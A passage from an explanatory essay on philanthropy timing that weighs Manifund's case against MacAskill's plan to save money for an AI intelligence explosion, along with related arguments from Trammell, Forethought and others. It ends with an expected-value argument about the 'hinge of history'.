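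Manifund is a charity that funds projects through other people's recommendations. Its *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* disputes the plan to save, even if the returns are real. According to Manifund, MacAskill's draft estimates that a large donor might give 5% of their budget before the end of 2029. Manifund would give 30% to 50% by then.

Its main reason is that other future donors own AI shares too. In its example, a donor who gives $1 billion this year provides half of all the funding. If the donor waits until the money has grown tenfold, everyone else's has too, and $10 billion is only 1% of a trillion-dollar total. If each doubling of total funding does the same amount of good, giving now does about 70 times as much good. MacAskill's plan would then make sense only if money could do at least 70 times as much good during the intelligence explosion for some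 other reason, such as cheap AI labour.

Trammell is known for defending patience, but his reasoning supports Manifund here. In his argument, a patient funder waits because other people spend too early. If most of the other money will arrive late, the same reasoning favors spending now, while funding is neglected.

Manifund also worries that handing hundreds of billions of dollars to AI systems might mean humans had already lost control. It says new organisations need time to learn their work and earn trust, which money can't buy later. MacAskill accepts much of this. He thinks the best use of money now is often whatever will let donors give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. He also worries that his whole argument fails if people can learn to give well only through years of experience. To guard against their values drifting while they wait, donors could irrevocably hand their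 money to independent foundations with fixed constitutions. He thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

The answer also depends on whether someone has money or skills to offer. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares a world in which AI fully automates its own research by 2027 with one in which this happens by 2035. It estimates that if people avoid an AI takeover, the future is worth 30% to 50% more in the slower case. A researcher who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the slower case should therefore focus on the faster one only if she could cut the risk there by more than about 1.5 points. Forethought thinks experienced researchers may well be able to do this, but funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in so little time. These estimates are rough guesses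 and don't account for how likely each date is.

Some grantmakers are already spending more so that a later jump to much larger sums will be less abrupt. *We need unhobbled donors* advises current funders to start new projects that richer donors can expand later. *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* recommends that funders of causes other than AI make more grants that will still be worthwhile if advanced AI comes soon.

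Some people still support long-term saving. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* points donors to a fund that the charity Founders Pledge runs for this purpose. But it concedes that nobody has a simple model of how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time, so its argument may not apply to that risk, which is the one that most concerns people who expect a singularity.

### A one in a thousand chance

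MacAskill doubts that we live at the hinge of history, but he doesn't ignore the possibility. He thinks its probability matters most for how longtermists divide their money between reducing near-term existential risk and either saving or building a movement. The probability needn't be high to justify spending a lot on reducing that risk. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* he wrote that even if the chance is 0.1% rather than 30%, it may be right to put significant resources into whatever would be best if we do live at the hinge.

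Suppose a grant to prevent engineered plagues would do 100,000 times as much good as the best ordinary charity if this is the decisive time, and no good if it isn't. Even if there is only a one in a thousand chance that this is the decisive time, the grant's expected good is 100 times that of the charity.
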